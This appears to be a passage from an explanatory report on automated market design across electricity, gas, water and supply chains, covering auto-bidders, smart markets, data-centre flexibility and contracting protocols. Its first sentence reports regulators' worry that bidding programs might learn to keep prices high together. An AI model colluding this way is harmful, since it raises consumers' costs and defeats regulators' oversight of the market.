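Regulators also worry that bidding programs might learn to keep prices high together. A more basic difficulty is telling why a rebid happened. JEC's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026), from an Australian consumer advocacy group, complains that there is no way to distinguish a legitimate reason for rebidding from a wish to increase profit. In March the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) had proposed that companies add the letters "AB" to the reason code of every automated rebid. SEC Energy supported this as simple and effective. Fluence opposed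 it, arguing that most companies use some automation and would label every rebid. Fluence may well be right, but labels on nearly every rebid would at least show how common auto-bidding is. In June the AER postponed revising its guideline, for reasons related to household devices.

### Homes and waterworks that bid

Most electricity users don't bid. They use what they want and pay later, so the program usually treats demand as a fixed number. Researchers have spent twenty years testing markets in which users bid too.

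The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran the best-known trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State in 2006 and 2007. It involved 112 homes, municipal water pumps and backup generators. One group of homes faced a price that changed every five minutes, while others paid a fixed or time-of-day price for comparison. Thermostats and other equipment bid in an auction for power from the generators and the wider grid. The researchers limited the supply from the wider grid to simulate all the participants sharing one overloaded line.

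Nobody had to think of a bid. The owner chose a temperature and a setting between comfort and savings, and the thermostat did the rest, roughly by this rule:

bid = average recent price + *k* × usual price variation × discomfort

Here *k* is the comfort setting, the usual variation is the standard deviation of recent prices, and discomfort runs from 0 at the preferred temperature to 1 at the coldest the owner will accept. Suppose the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the standard deviation is 2 cents and *k* is 2. The bid for a house halfway to that limit is 12 cents. If the auction settles at 11 cents, the heating comes on. If it settles at 13 cents, the heating stays off, the house cools a little and the next bid is higher.

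The auction kept imported power under the limit for almost the whole year. The laboratory reported that participants saved about 10% on their bills and that peak load fell by about 15%. The participants were volunteers with free equipment, so an ordinary neighbourhood might respond less. The design did avoid a problem in Wörner's neighbourhood trial, where many offers went unmatched because participants set fixed price limits.

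American Electric Power, a large utility, tested this kind of market in Ohio in its gridSMART project. In the summer of 2013, air conditioners in about 200 homes on four local circuits bid every five minutes in a market based on PJM's wholesale price. Each circuit had too few participating homes to relieve a real overload, so the researchers imposed artificial ones. The air conditioners used less power when the price rose, but afterwards they used more than usual to cool the houses again, so part of the reduction was only a delay.

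Australia planned to bring household devices into its main market in May 2027, with companies bidding on behalf of thousands of batteries and appliances. One problem is that a home's meter doesn't separate a flexible car charger from the fridge, so the company has to bid for both. When power is very scarce, the program could order the company to cut consumption below what the fridges need. In 2026 the market operator, AEMO, proposed pausing the scheme, so the regulator, the AER, put off revising its guideline.

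### Data centres that sell flexibility

Data centres could be worth more to the grid than homes because each one is so large. Researchers at Berkeley Lab estimate that data centres could use up to 15% of American electricity by 2030, up from 5% in 2024 (Howland, 2026, *GETs, demand response can ease near-term data center electricity price pressure*). Data centres can also delay some of their work. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours by slowing or delaying less urgent jobs.

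Ordinary electricity prices are too low to make a data centre adjust its power use. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts and the chip rents for $3 an hour, each megawatt-hour of computing brings in $2,000, so it hardly matters whether the power costs $20 or $60. Owners badly want a grid connection, though, and Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that they are offering flexibility to get one sooner. Utilities and data centres still lack common guidelines for how this flexibility should work.

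OpenAI has made one of the largest such deals. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that the company has pledged to cut up to 1,000 MW, about as much as 700,000 homes use, at a planned campus in Georgia when the grid is under strain. Under a 25-year agreement, Georgia Power can reduce the electricity it delivers to the site at certain times, and it expects to build fewer power stations as a result. According to *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026), the state's regulator approved the contract in August 2026, but deliveries will start only between 2028 and 2032, so the arrangement is still untested.

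In Georgia, people at the two companies negotiated the terms in advance, including the size of the cut, though software will probably choose which jobs to pause. The thermostats of the Olympic Peninsula instead bid into a market. If the campus did the same, its bid would give the price at which it prefers to stop, and a program would compare that bid with every other way of covering the shortage.

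Attitudes have changed quickly, though. OpenAI's head of energy policy told Geman that a year earlier another large company was still defending "the five nines", meaning power 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. He doesn't think anyone is doing that now. Grid operators already pay other customers to reduce their use. EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026) reports that PJM called on these reductions on nine days in 2026 up to mid-October, by which time it had about 11,000 MW of data centres connected. Planned reductions like these help the grid, unlike many data centres disconnecting at once without warning.

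### What people still do

People write the rules, including the maximum price, the penalties for breaking each limit and the deadline for rebids. According to Mallesons' *NEM Review final report released*, a government-backed panel led by Tim Nelson confirmed Australia's basic market design in December 2025, which pays generators for energy, not for keeping capacity in reserve. SEC Energy and the AER agree that the people who wrote the present rules did not have batteries, auto-bidders or AI in mind.

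People also set the strategy. Fluence insists that there is a "human hand" behind every bid. Its customers' traders choose the price bands, the risk limits and how heavily to use the battery, and at least one of them is on shift day and night. They can also enter bids by hand, and Fluence says that on several days of very high prices in June 2025 many batteries rebid less often than usual because traders had taken more direct control. Fluence was arguing against new regulation, so it had reason to stress the human role. Its account is still compatible with the regulator's description of "little or no human intervention" in each rebid, because on an ordinary afternoon a trader has set the limits but nobody approves the individual changes.

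The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) compared how seven large batteries in New South Wales bid when supply was tightest. The two whose owners had little else to sell offered 60% of their capacity below the market price, while the five owned by companies with many other power stations offered only 35%. This may be because a company with other plants running gains more from a high price, but seven batteries are a small sample.

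A company is responsible for every bid it submits, even if no person reviewed it. The AER expects companies to check the auto-bidders they buy, and it considers a system higher risk if it sends bids straight to AEMO without giving the company a chance to verify or change them. It accepts automatic logs of the inputs, logic and outputs as records. The AER's bulletin has no legal force of its own.

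Control room staff handle situations the program can't, but they don't choose each plant's output in a normal interval. They can add a limit to the calculation when something on the network changes, order a plant to run, or have supply to some customers cut off. If the usual channels fail, AEMO can issue its instructions by other means, and in an extreme case it can suspend the market. PJM's manuals are less clear about the role of staff. PJM (2016) describes a dispatch calculation that runs automatically every five minutes, while PJM (2020) bases prices on the latest "approved" solution but doesn't make clear whether approval requires any judgment.

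## Water and gas: sharing supplies that flow through pipes

A factory that buys gas also needs space in a pipeline to carry it. If it buys the two separately, it may pay for the gas and then find the pipeline full. In the late 1980s the economists Kevin McCabe, Stephen Rassenti and Vernon Smith designed what they called a smart market, an auction in which a computer settles both purchases at once.

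### One auction for the gas and the pipeline

*Designing ‘Smart’ Computer-Assisted Markets* (Smith and Rassenti, 2010) describes a gas market in which buyers bid for gas delivered to their own location, well owners offer gas at the wellhead, and pipeline owners offer capacity on each stretch of pipe. An algorithm then finds the production, deliveries and pipeline use that maximise the total gains from trade, and calculates a price at every point of the network.

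Suppose a well offers 100 units at $2 each, and the only pipeline to a town offers capacity for 70 units at $1 each. In the town, a power station bids $6 a unit for up to 50 units, and a glassworks bids $5 a unit for up to 50. A delivered unit costs $3, less than either bid, but the pipeline can carry only 70 of the 100 units the buyers want. The program gives the power station 50 and the glassworks 20, for a total gain of $190. The price in town is $5, which is what the glassworks would pay for one more unit. The price at the well is $2, and the pipeline owner gets the $3 difference on each unit.

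The owner could earn more by offering less capacity. With only 49 units on offer, the power station would take all of them and the price in town would rise to $6. The owner's profit would rise from $140 to $147, while the total gain would fall from $190 to $147.

To deal with this, Smith and his colleagues proposed cotenancy, in which several companies own tradable shares of one pipeline and compete to sell their capacity. If two companies owned 35 units each, one of them would have to hold back 21 units to get the same price rise, and its profit would drop from $70 to $42. Neither would do it alone, though they might still do it together. Rassenti, Smith and Wilson (2002), in *Using Experiments to Inform the Privatization/Deregulation Movement in Electricity*, recount that the American energy regulator paid for a laboratory test of cotenancy on a gas network, but concede that many practical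 difficulties remain. The problem is a real one in eastern Australia, where AER's *Wholesale gas performance report* (2026) describes the ownership of pipeline transport as heavily concentrated.

### What the laboratory found

Economists traditionally thought that pipelines and power grids needed regulation, because one large network is cheaper than several small ones and all its parts affect each other. In *Smart Computer-Assisted Markets*, McCabe, Rassenti and Smith (1991) used laboratory experiments to study whether an auction could replace regulation. Participants traded for cash, and the researchers kept reprogramming the gas auction over about five years as they saw how small changes in the rules affected the results.

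They measured efficiency, the share of the largest possible gain that the traders achieved. In the example above, the pipeline owner's trick cuts it from 100% to 77%. The clearest figures come from the electricity version of the design, for which Rassenti and colleagues report efficiencies of roughly 90 to 100% even with very few participants. In one set-up, four bulk buyers and six generating companies traded over a three-point network for 30 periods. The participants had played before. The experiment tested only short-run trading, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have built the right pipelines or power stations.

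An earlier pilot went worse because sellers found it easy to push prices up. Nine generating companies sold to three demand centres that needed a fixed amount of power, and the buyers could not offer to go without when the price got too high. Real gas markets have a similar weakness, because most people who heat their homes with gas never see the hourly price.

### The gas market in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria has run a computer-cleared gas market since March 1999. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Natural Gas subject to Engineering Constraints* (Rudkevich and Zlotnik, 2017) described it as the only exception at a time when physics-based gas markets were otherwise still a research topic. In the United States, companies hold pipeline capacity at regulated rates, resell what they don't need, and trade the gas itself mostly through bilateral deals. Published prices change once a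 day, except that Friday's price applies all weekend.

A market operator has more time to act with gas than with electricity. Pipelines store gas under pressure, and the amount stored, called linepack, rises and falls over the day. In Victoria, households use the most gas in the early morning and early evening, while producers supply it at a fairly steady rate. According to AEMO's *Declared Wholesale Gas Market (DWGM) Technical Guide* (2023), the operator therefore needs only five regular schedules a day, starting at 6 am, instead of a new one every five minutes.

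The physics is harder, however. For a steady flow *φ* through a pipe, the pressures at the two ends obey

(pressure in)² − (pressure out)² = *β* × *φ*²

where *β* measures the pipe's resistance. Doubling the flow takes four times the difference in squared pressure, and a linear program can't express a relationship like that directly. Pepper, Ring and colleagues, in *Implementation of a Scheduling and Pricing Model for Natural Gas*, explain that Victoria's software replaces the curve with straight-line approximations and solves the problem repeatedly to improve them.

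Unlike the smart market, Victoria calculates the price in a separate run of the software, which replaces the pipe network with an imaginary tank of infinite size and unlimited transport capacity. This gives one price for the whole system, but the price can't show where the pipes are full. If a bottleneck forces AEMO to use a more expensive supplier, it pays that supplier extra and recovers the cost from other participants, partly according to who caused it.

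Most buyers are represented in the gas market by forecasts of their use rather than by price bids. AEMO lists exports to other states and gas put into underground storage as the withdrawals that respond to price. For nearly everyone else, retailers submit a forecast of what their customers will use. Gas-fired power stations are also represented mainly by forecasts, even though they can change their electricity bids every five minutes.

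AEMO's *Wholesale Market Gas Scheduling Procedures* allow people to override the demand forecast, add constraints and issue extra schedules between the regular ones. A price cap also applies automatically. According to the AER, if the prices from the last 35 schedules (a week's worth) add up to $1,400, an average of $40 a gigajoule, the price can't exceed $40 for a time.

Outside Victoria's system, a more limited auction in eastern Australia sells pipeline capacity for the next day that its holders have left unused. Buyers must still get the gas separately, so the auction solves only half of the problem the smart market was meant to solve. The AER's *Wholesale gas market focus report* (2024) finds that this unused capacity has shrunk sharply on some key routes, but that many companies elsewhere still book more firm capacity than they typically need.

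### Why water is harder to auction

Rassenti and Smith later worked with James Murphy, Ariel Dinar and Richard Howitt on a water version, with a laboratory network modelled on California's rivers and canals. Water, like gas, flows through a network with limited capacity, but wholesale water trade is rare. Raffensperger and Milke (2017), in *Smart Markets for Water Resources*, blame this on high transaction costs. A buyer may need a lawyer and a hydrologist to find out whether a trade is allowed. They propose an auction that includes a model of the water system, so that the computer can check the effects of all the trades together.

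Suppose a farm has the right to take 100 units of water from a river. Its crops use 60, and the other 40, called the return flow, drain back and supply a town downstream. If the farm sells all 100 units to a factory in another basin, the town loses its 40 units though it had no part in the sale. The farm should therefore be able to sell only the 60 it consumes. But that amount depends on the soil, the crop and the irrigation method, and a farmer who installs more efficient sprinklers may reduce the return flow without selling anything.

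A water sale can also hurt people who never used the water, such as farm workers whose employer stops planting. Murphy, Dinar and colleagues compared ways of protecting them in laboratory experiments, reported in *Mechanisms for Addressing Third-Party Impacts Resulting From Voluntary Water Transfers*. Letting the affected people bid against a transfer is best in theory, but each has a reason to let the others pay, and their bids may make prices unstable. Fixed limits on exports keep the market steadier but block some worthwhile trades. The researchers favour taxing transfers and using the money to compensate the people harmed. That seems sensible, although somebody still has to decide who was harmed and how much they lost.

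Water left in a river can serve several users in turn. Suppose an environmental agency would pay $30 to keep a unit of water in one stretch for the fish, and a town further down would pay $50 to take out the same unit. In an ordinary auction, both would lose to an upstream farm that bids $70, even though together they would pay $80. A smart market can add the two bids. Murphy, Dinar and colleagues studied this kind of market in *Incorporating Instream Flow Values into a Water Market*, with a trader who represented the value of the flow.

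A unit of salty drainage water can't replace a unit of drinking water, so the market needs limits on quality as well as quantity. Water also travels slowly. A release from Hume Dam on the upper Murray River takes about a month to reach South Australia, and by then rain may have made it unnecessary.

A chip factory could easily outbid a poor household for the water it needs to drink, and the algorithm would record this as a gain. The usual solution is to set aside enough water for drinking and sanitation before the auction starts. The auction can then show how much this reserve costs other users, but it can't determine how large the reserve should be.

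### The Murray-Darling Basin

The largest test of water trading is the Murray-Darling Basin, which covers about a million square kilometres of south-eastern Australia. Governments there began capping withdrawals in the 1990s, so anyone who wants more water generally has to buy it from an existing user. They also separated water rights from land, which lets farmers sell their water without selling their farms.

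A water entitlement is a lasting share of the water from a particular source. During each season the state credits the entitlement with an allocation, a volume that depends on how much water the reservoirs hold. An entitlement to 100 megalitres yields 60 in a year with a 60% allocation. Holders can sell a year's allocation or the entitlement itself.

| Step | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|
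| Limiting total withdrawals | Governments, through law and a basin-wide plan |
| Announcing seasonal allocations | State officials, with the help of reservoir and river models |
| Matching buyers with sellers | Online exchanges, automatically, or human brokers |
| Approving a trade | State authorities, with software checking many routine applications |
| Releasing water from dams | River operators, who plan days or weeks ahead |
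| Delivering water to farms | Computer-controlled channel gates in some irrigation districts |

Software handles parts of water trading and the last few kilometres of delivery, but people decide how much water can be traded and that critical human needs come first.

Trading rules in the Murray-Darling Basin deal with bottlenecks one at a time, whereas a smart market would solve for all trades and flows together. The best-known bottleneck is the Barmah Choke, a narrow stretch of the Murray. When it limits deliveries, buyers downstream can generally bring in water from upstream only if other people have traded in the opposite direction. Traders have often had to race to use the capacity this frees up. A smart market would sell that capacity to whoever valued it most, and the price would show what the bottleneck costs.

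The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission reported in 2021 that water trade in the Murray-Darling Basin was worth about A$1.8 billion a year, but that brokers faced few rules and traders lacked good information. Software trading agents would not fix either problem by themselves. If price records are incomplete, the agents would make decisions faster but with the same gaps in their information.

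### Making water when power is cheap

Power, gas and water also depend on one another. Power stations burn gas, waterworks use electricity to pump and treat water, and some pipelines use electric compressors to push the gas along. Rudkevich and Zlotnik approximate a compressor's energy use as

*E* = *η* × *φ* × (*α*<sup>2*m*</sup> − 1)

where *φ* is the gas flow, *α* is the factor by which the compressor raises the pressure, and *η* and *m* are constants for the equipment and the gas. Their program subtracts the cost of the electricity from the gains of trading gas, so a high power price can make it better to send less gas. But the power price may itself be high because gas is short. Solving the gas problem first and the power problem afterwards misses this loop.

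A joint program puts all the uses of electricity into one constraint. In each hour *t*, with electricity in megawatt-hours,

generation<sub>*t*</sub> = ordinary demand<sub>*t*</sub> + compressors<sub>*t*</sub> + 3.5 × *w*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *w* is the seawater a plant desalinates, in thousands of cubic metres, and 3.5 is the number of megawatt-hours a modern plant typically uses per thousand cubic metres. Another constraint links the hours by requiring the water in the tank at the end of each hour to equal the water at the start, plus what the plant made, minus what people used.

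Suppose a town uses a steady 5,000 cubic metres of water an hour, and its plant can make twice that. Power costs $30 per megawatt-hour for half the day and $90 for the other half. Running the plant at a constant rate costs $25,200 a day in power. With a 60,000 cubic metre tank, the plant can make all the water in the cheap hours, which halves the bill to $12,600.

But the plant draws 35 MW at full output. If the grid has only 28 MW of cheap power to spare, the plant has to make a fifth of its water in the expensive hours, and the daily bill is $17,640. A water company that planned from yesterday's prices alone would miss this limit, as would every other company making the same plan. The joint program would account for it before any pump started.

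Some of this coordination is already ordinary practice. Water utilities have long pumped at night to get cheaper power, and on the Olympic Peninsula municipal pumps bid in the same trial auction as the thermostats. Rudkevich and Zlotnik calculated gas flow and compressor power together, but only on model networks. In 2017 they noted that American proposals for coordinating gas with electricity mostly involved sharing more information and changing the timing of decisions. They wanted gas prices that vary within the day, which would give companies a reason to act on the information.

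Separate ownership may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. A single program would need private data from the grid, the pipeline and the waterworks, and each has its own regulator. With dual decomposition, each operator could instead solve its own problem using trial prices for power and gas in every hour. The operators would still have to agree on who pays if the best joint plan makes one of them worse off.

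### Selling by-products at Kalundborg

Plants can also supply each other with what they would otherwise throw away. In the Danish port of Kalundborg, a power station has sold steam to a refinery and a pharmaceutical plant since the early 1980s. It later sold a plasterboard factory the gypsum it produced while removing sulphur from its smoke. Over several decades, the local companies and the municipality have set up more than 20 exchanges of energy, water and materials. Managers who knew each other negotiated these one deal at a time, without a master plan, and control systems now handle much of the daily flow.

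A by-product can have a negative price. Suppose the power station would pay $10 a tonne to dump its gypsum, while the factory pays $20 a tonne for mined gypsum and would spend $12 a tonne to collect and dry the power station's gypsum instead. The exchange saves $18 a tonne. Any price between −$10 and $8 leaves both sides better off, and the price they settle on depends on how they bargain.

Software could find such deals. Britain's National Industrial Symbiosis Programme, which began nationwide in 2005, relied on staff to introduce companies to each other, and such brokers now use databases that match one plant's waste with another's needs. Researchers have also simulated software agents that choose partners and divide the savings, but these agents have not taken over the contracts of a place like Kalundborg. A database entry may omit an impurity that would ruin the product, and a company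 that takes in waste may need a permit and take on legal liability.

The supply of a by-product also depends on demand for something else. Kalundborg's power station made gypsum because it burned coal, and when it switched to wood chips, which contain very little sulphur, it had hardly any gypsum to sell. No price offered by an agent buying gypsum for the plasterboard factory would have been a good enough reason to keep burning coal.

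## Finding suppliers and carriers and committing to all of them at once

When Kalundborg's power station stopped burning coal, the plasterboard factory that used its gypsum had to find another source. Replacing a supplier means finding out who can deliver the right material, comparing offers, booking transport and agreeing on a date. Software can do each of these steps, but it is harder to arrange ten such contracts at once when losing one would make the other nine worthless.

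### One order, step by step

Many schemes for letting machines hand out work go back to the Contract Net, which Smith designed for networks of computers that solve a problem together (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). A computer with a task announces it, computers that could do it send bids, and the announcer awards the task to the best bidder. The winner can split the task and announce the parts in the same way, so a chain of subcontractors can form without anyone designing it.

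Two German engineering associations, VDI and VDE, adapted this procedure for industry in a 2020 standard, VDI/VDE 2193. It works with the Asset Administration Shell, a standard digital record of a machine or product that other companies' software can read. Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Stage Service Negotiation in Value Networks with Proactive AAS*, tried out the combination in a Stuttgart testbed that makes customised multi-key tools. They treated its warehouse, milling shop, engraver and assembler as four separate companies. An order for engraving goes like this:

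| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Description | The product's digital record lists the services it needs, their order and the required quality |
| Call for proposals | The product's software broadcasts a request for engraving |
| Bid | The engraver's software checks that it can reach the quality and has capacity free, reserves that capacity and offers a price of €0.90 |
| Award | The product's software discards late or unsuitable offers, orders from the cheapest remaining bidder and rejects the others; if no offer is suitable, it waits 15 seconds and tries again, up to 30 times |
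| Confirmation | The engraver's software accepts the order and creates a job |
| Delivery | The job runs (in the test, a 20-second delay stood in for the machine), and the engraver's software reports the result |
| Payment | Not part of the test |

Both companies' software must define "engraving" and "quality level 3" the same way. The Stuttgart team assumed shared definitions, but real companies could need months of work to agree on them.

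### What companies use in 2026

Few factories, if any, buy this way yet. *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications* (Dietrich, Lechler and Verl, 2026) describes automatic negotiation between these digital records as still a subject of research. It reports no common implementation and only a handful of participants in earlier prototypes. In its own simulation, with up to 512 buyers and 256 suppliers, the largest runs took as long as 360 seconds, although the work and the waiting for replies should have taken about 30 seconds.

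Starting so many programs at once caused part of the delay, and the rules probably contributed too. An offer binds the supplier, so a supplier waiting for an answer can't bid for another job, and at large scale buyers had to repeat their calls about four times on average. One remedy is for suppliers to collect several requests before choosing which to answer. In the later Stuttgart test by Dietrich and colleagues, this cut the time to process five products from 548 seconds to 488.

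Catena-X, a data-sharing network that carmakers and their suppliers have used since 2023, is further along but does less. Members exchange part histories, carbon footprints, and demand and capacity forecasts. Their software negotiates contracts automatically, but these contracts only cover who may use which data and for what purpose. A supplier might learn through Catena-X that a carmaker will need 5,000 more brackets in March, but the two companies still place and accept the order outside the network.

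Many companies place routine orders through electronic data interchange, a decades-old set of fixed message formats for orders, shipping notices and invoices. It works well between companies that already have a contract and a connection, but they can't use it to find new suppliers.

Newer protocols are meant for AI agents. Google released Agent2Agent in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could describe their abilities and pass each other tasks. In September, Google released the Agent Payments Protocol, in which an agent carries a digitally signed mandate recording what its user has authorised it to buy. OpenAI and Stripe published a protocol for checkout inside a chatbot the same month, and Coinbase's x402 lets software pay for a web service as part of the request.

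These payment protocols were designed mainly for shopping and online services. More than 60 organisations backed Google's protocol at its launch, but that doesn't show how many purchases go through it, or how many of those are for factory supplies. Payment also rarely delays an industrial order. A chemical buyer usually pays on an invoice weeks after delivery, and cares more about the purity certificate and who pays if the tanker is late.

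*Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021), a review of software agents in supply chains, found no attempts to work out which negotiation protocol suits which application.

### How software already assigns trucks

In freight, software routinely picks the supplier. A large American company typically holds a yearly tender that gives it a ranked list of carriers for each route. When a load is ready, the company's software sends an electronic offer to the first carrier on the list. If that carrier declines or doesn't answer in time, the offer goes to the next one. Many carriers' systems also reply automatically. People set the ranking and the rates beforehand, but nobody has to approve the choice of carrier for an ordinary load.

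The yearly contract usually fixes the price without obliging the carrier to take every load. If three carriers each accept 80% of offers independently, all three will refuse the same load less than 1% of the time. But in a truck shortage they tend to refuse at the same time, and the company has to pay more on the open market.

Carriers can also pass work to each other. In the early 1990s, researchers extended the Contract Net so that dispatch centres of different companies could exchange deliveries, and tested it with real data. Suppose a delivery would cost one centre $90 because its truck would have to detour, but another centre has a truck nearby that could do it for $30. If the first centre pays the second any price between $30 and $90, both are better off.

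### Ten inputs or none

Suppose a product needs ten inputs, transport included, and the plant secures each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of getting the full set is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

If failures are independent, the plant would have to secure each input with a probability of about 99.5% to get the full set 95% of the time. If a single port strike caused all the failures, they would happen together, and a 95% chance of securing each input would be enough.

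If the plant signs binding contracts one by one and stops at the first failure, it fails in 40% of cases, after buying four inputs on average. If nine inputs are nearly certain and one is doubtful, the plant should therefore secure the doubtful one first, so that a failure costs it little.

The Stuttgart software can't do this, because it negotiates a service only after the steps it depends on are finished. Dietrich and colleagues tested five products, including one that no supplier was capable of completing and one for which no feasible offer existed. The software still carried out every step it could, which left products incomplete.

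Choosing the cheapest bid at each step can also make a later step impossible. Walsh and Wellman (2011), in *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation*, show this for the Contract Net with an abstract network. As a concrete example, suppose a plant needs purified solvent, and the region has only one tanker to deliver it. Refiner A bids $5,000 and refiner B bids $6,000. Refiner A needs the tanker to fetch its raw material, while refiner B gets its own through a pipe. The plant chooses A, and A books the tanker, which leaves none to deliver the solvent.

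### Simultaneous auctions

Walsh and Wellman's remedy is to auction every good in the chain, including transport, at the same time. Each producer starts by bidding zero for its inputs. It raises its bid for an input only when it is losing that input but winning the sale of its own product, and it raises its asking price as its inputs become more expensive. Prices can only go up, and no contract takes effect until bids stop changing.

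In the tanker example, the plant and refiner A would bid against each other for the tanker. Once the tanker's price rose by more than $1,000, A's solvent would cost more than B's, and the plant would switch to B. Neither the plant nor the refiners would need to know how the rest of the chain worked.

However, there may be no prices that lead to the best outcome. Suppose a tanker and a batch of solvent are for sale. Together they are worth $10,000 to plant A, which has no use for one without the other. Plant B could make $6,000 with either one but has no use for both. The best outcome is for A to get both. But B will bid unless each costs at least $6,000, and A won't pay $12,000 for the pair. In simultaneous auctions, B would keep bidding for whichever was cheaper until both reached about $5,000. Plant A would then give up on one and could be left paying $5,000 for a tanker it can't use.

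Walsh and Wellman call this a dead end. They prove that balancing prices always exist if no producer needs more than one input, or if the network never has more than one route between any two points. Real factories often meet neither condition. A plant that needs solvent and gas, both delivered by the same trucking company, has two inputs and two routes back to that company.

The researchers simulated their auctions on several small supply chains with random costs and measured efficiency (the share of the best possible gain achieved). They then let producers that were missing an input cancel their other purchases.

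| Simulated supply chain | Do balancing prices exist? | Binding contracts | With right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many final buyers | Yes | 12% | 99.6% |
| Two final buyers | Yes | 73% | 99% |
| Two final buyers | No | 27% | 69% |
| Scarce shared input, as with the tanker | Yes | −532% | 99% |
| Scarce shared input, as with the tanker | No | −1,823% | 0% |

A negative figure means that suppliers spent more on making unused parts than the whole chain could have gained. The −532% is largely due to one very bad run. The simulated companies also bid by a simple rule, so the figures are weak evidence of how the auctions would work if companies tried to outwit each other.

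The right to cancel nearly solves the problem when balancing prices exist, but otherwise it mostly limits the damage. If plant A could cancel the tanker, it would save its $5,000, but plant B would still have the solvent and the total value would still be $6,000 instead of $10,000. Better bidding may not be enough either. Walsh and Wellman knew of no bidding rule, other than not bidding, that would protect a producer with several inputs in every network.

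### Who pays for the right to cancel

A cancelled order costs the supplier something, which may have turned away another customer. In the ten-input example, the plant ends up with an average of 1.6 useless inputs per attempt, counting successful attempts as zero. If each input costs $10,000 and resells for half that, the plant loses about $8,200 per attempt under binding contracts. If a supplier loses only $500 when the plant cancels, the plant could compensate every cancelled supplier for about $820 per attempt. Paying to cancel is much cheaper here, but it wouldn't be for a made-to-order part that nobody else wants.

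If cancelling is free, buyers have a reason to reserve more than they need and decide later. Walsh and Wellman also point out that somebody has to make sure only producers missing an input cancel.

The VDI/VDE procedure gives buyers a short right of this kind, since an offer binds the supplier but the buyer can still reject it. A plant could collect offers for all ten inputs and accept them only once the set was complete. But all ten offers would have to be open at the same time, and every supplier would be holding capacity it couldn't offer to anyone else. If hundreds of buyers did this, the delays that Dietrich, Lechler and Verl measured would probably get worse.

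### Bidding for whole packages

In a combinatorial auction, companies can bid for a package and pay only if they get all of it. Plant A would offer $10,000 for the tanker and the solvent together. A program would compare this with plant B's $6,000 bid and give both to A, so neither plant could be stuck with only one of the two.

Trucking companies have a similar problem, because a truck that delivers a load has to come back. Suppose a one-way trip costs $1,000 loaded and $800 empty. A carrier bidding for one direction alone has to charge $1,800 to cover the empty return. It could serve both directions for $2,000, but if the two directions are auctioned separately, it might win only one.

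Sears Logistics Services, which arranged transport for the American retailer Sears, was the first buyer of trucking services to accept package bids, in which a carrier names one price for a set of routes. A computer then searched for the cheapest combination of bids that covered every route. In 1993 the company saved 13% compared with its earlier buying method. The contracts were long-term, so Sears and the carriers had more time to prepare than a plant that needs a tanker the same afternoon.

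The main drawbacks of package bidding are its complexity and the need for everyone to bid in the same auction. The number of possible packages doubles with every item, so ten inputs allow 1,023 packages, and with hundreds of routes no carrier could price them all. Choosing the best combination of bids is also a hard computing problem in the worst case, although modern optimisation programs solve many large cases. To bid in the same auction, suppliers of solvent, gas and transport who now sell separately would need common rules and an operator they all trusted.

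Packages aren't needed in simpler chains, where each stage turns one input into the next product, such as ore into metal and metal into wire. *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2011) presents linked auctions for these chains that can be computed quickly and come close to the best outcome without a subsidy. Reaching the best outcome requires someone to cover a deficit.

### When no one wants to change partners

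Even after a plant has found all its suppliers, one of them might get a better offer and leave, which could set off a new round of searching. Economists call a set of contracts stable if no group of companies would gain by signing new contracts with each other and dropping some of their old ones. *Trading Networks with Bilateral Contracts* (Fleiner, Jankó and colleagues, 2015) reviews when such a set exists.

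The main results all require companies to treat their inputs as substitutes for each other, and likewise their outputs. A plant that can buy solvent from either of two suppliers meets this condition, but one that needs both solvent and water does not.

| Result | Further conditions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrovsky (2008) | Goods flow in one direction, from raw materials to final buyers | A set of contracts that no chain of buyers and sellers would jointly abandon |
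| Hatfield and Kominers (2012) | The same | The set is stable against any group of companies |
| Hatfield and others (2013) | Goods may flow in circles, but money must move freely between companies, without sales taxes, bargaining costs or limits on credit | A stable set exists |
| Fleiner and colleagues | Goods may flow in circles, and money need not move freely | A set that survives if companies change their contracts one pair at a time |

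Circles are common among utilities. A waterworks, for example, buys electricity from a power station that buys cooling water from the waterworks. When money can't move freely, a circle like this can leave no stable set, and deciding whether one exists is computationally intractable in general. Fleiner and colleagues argue that their weaker guarantee is still useful because a group of companies has trouble switching all at once. Software agents may find this easier than people do, which would make the weaker guarantee less reassuring.

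These theorems don't cover a factory that needs ten different inputs, because they rule out complementary inputs. Fleiner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that modern manufacturers rely on many such inputs. The factory's contracts could still be stable, but nothing guarantees it. Even a stable set of contracts can be wasteful, since another arrangement might make everyone better off.

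### The Supply Chain Management League

The largest regular test of contracting software is a competition called the Supply Chain Management League. Researchers and students enter programs that each run a simulated factory and negotiate its purchases and sales with other entrants' programs. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that 20 teams qualified in 2025.

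Each factory negotiates privately with several partners at once. Suppose it needs 10 units of an input and has five possible suppliers, each of which accepts a request 80% of the time. If it asks each for 2 units, it gets 8 on average and may have to pay a penalty for failing to deliver its own product. If it asks each for 3, it gets 12 on average and has to store or dispose of the surplus.

In the League's OneShot track, the task is almost entirely this matching of quantities. The rules in *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) allow only two neighbouring prices in a negotiation and require same-day delivery. In the Standard track, factories can also store goods and negotiate delivery dates.

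*Supply Chain Management League (std-collusion)* (Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2023) describes older rules under which either side could drop an agreement without penalty by refusing to sign it. In the League's current game, an agreement binds both sides as soon as it is made. The organisers changed other rules as well, so comparing scores across the years wouldn't show which approach to cancellation works better.

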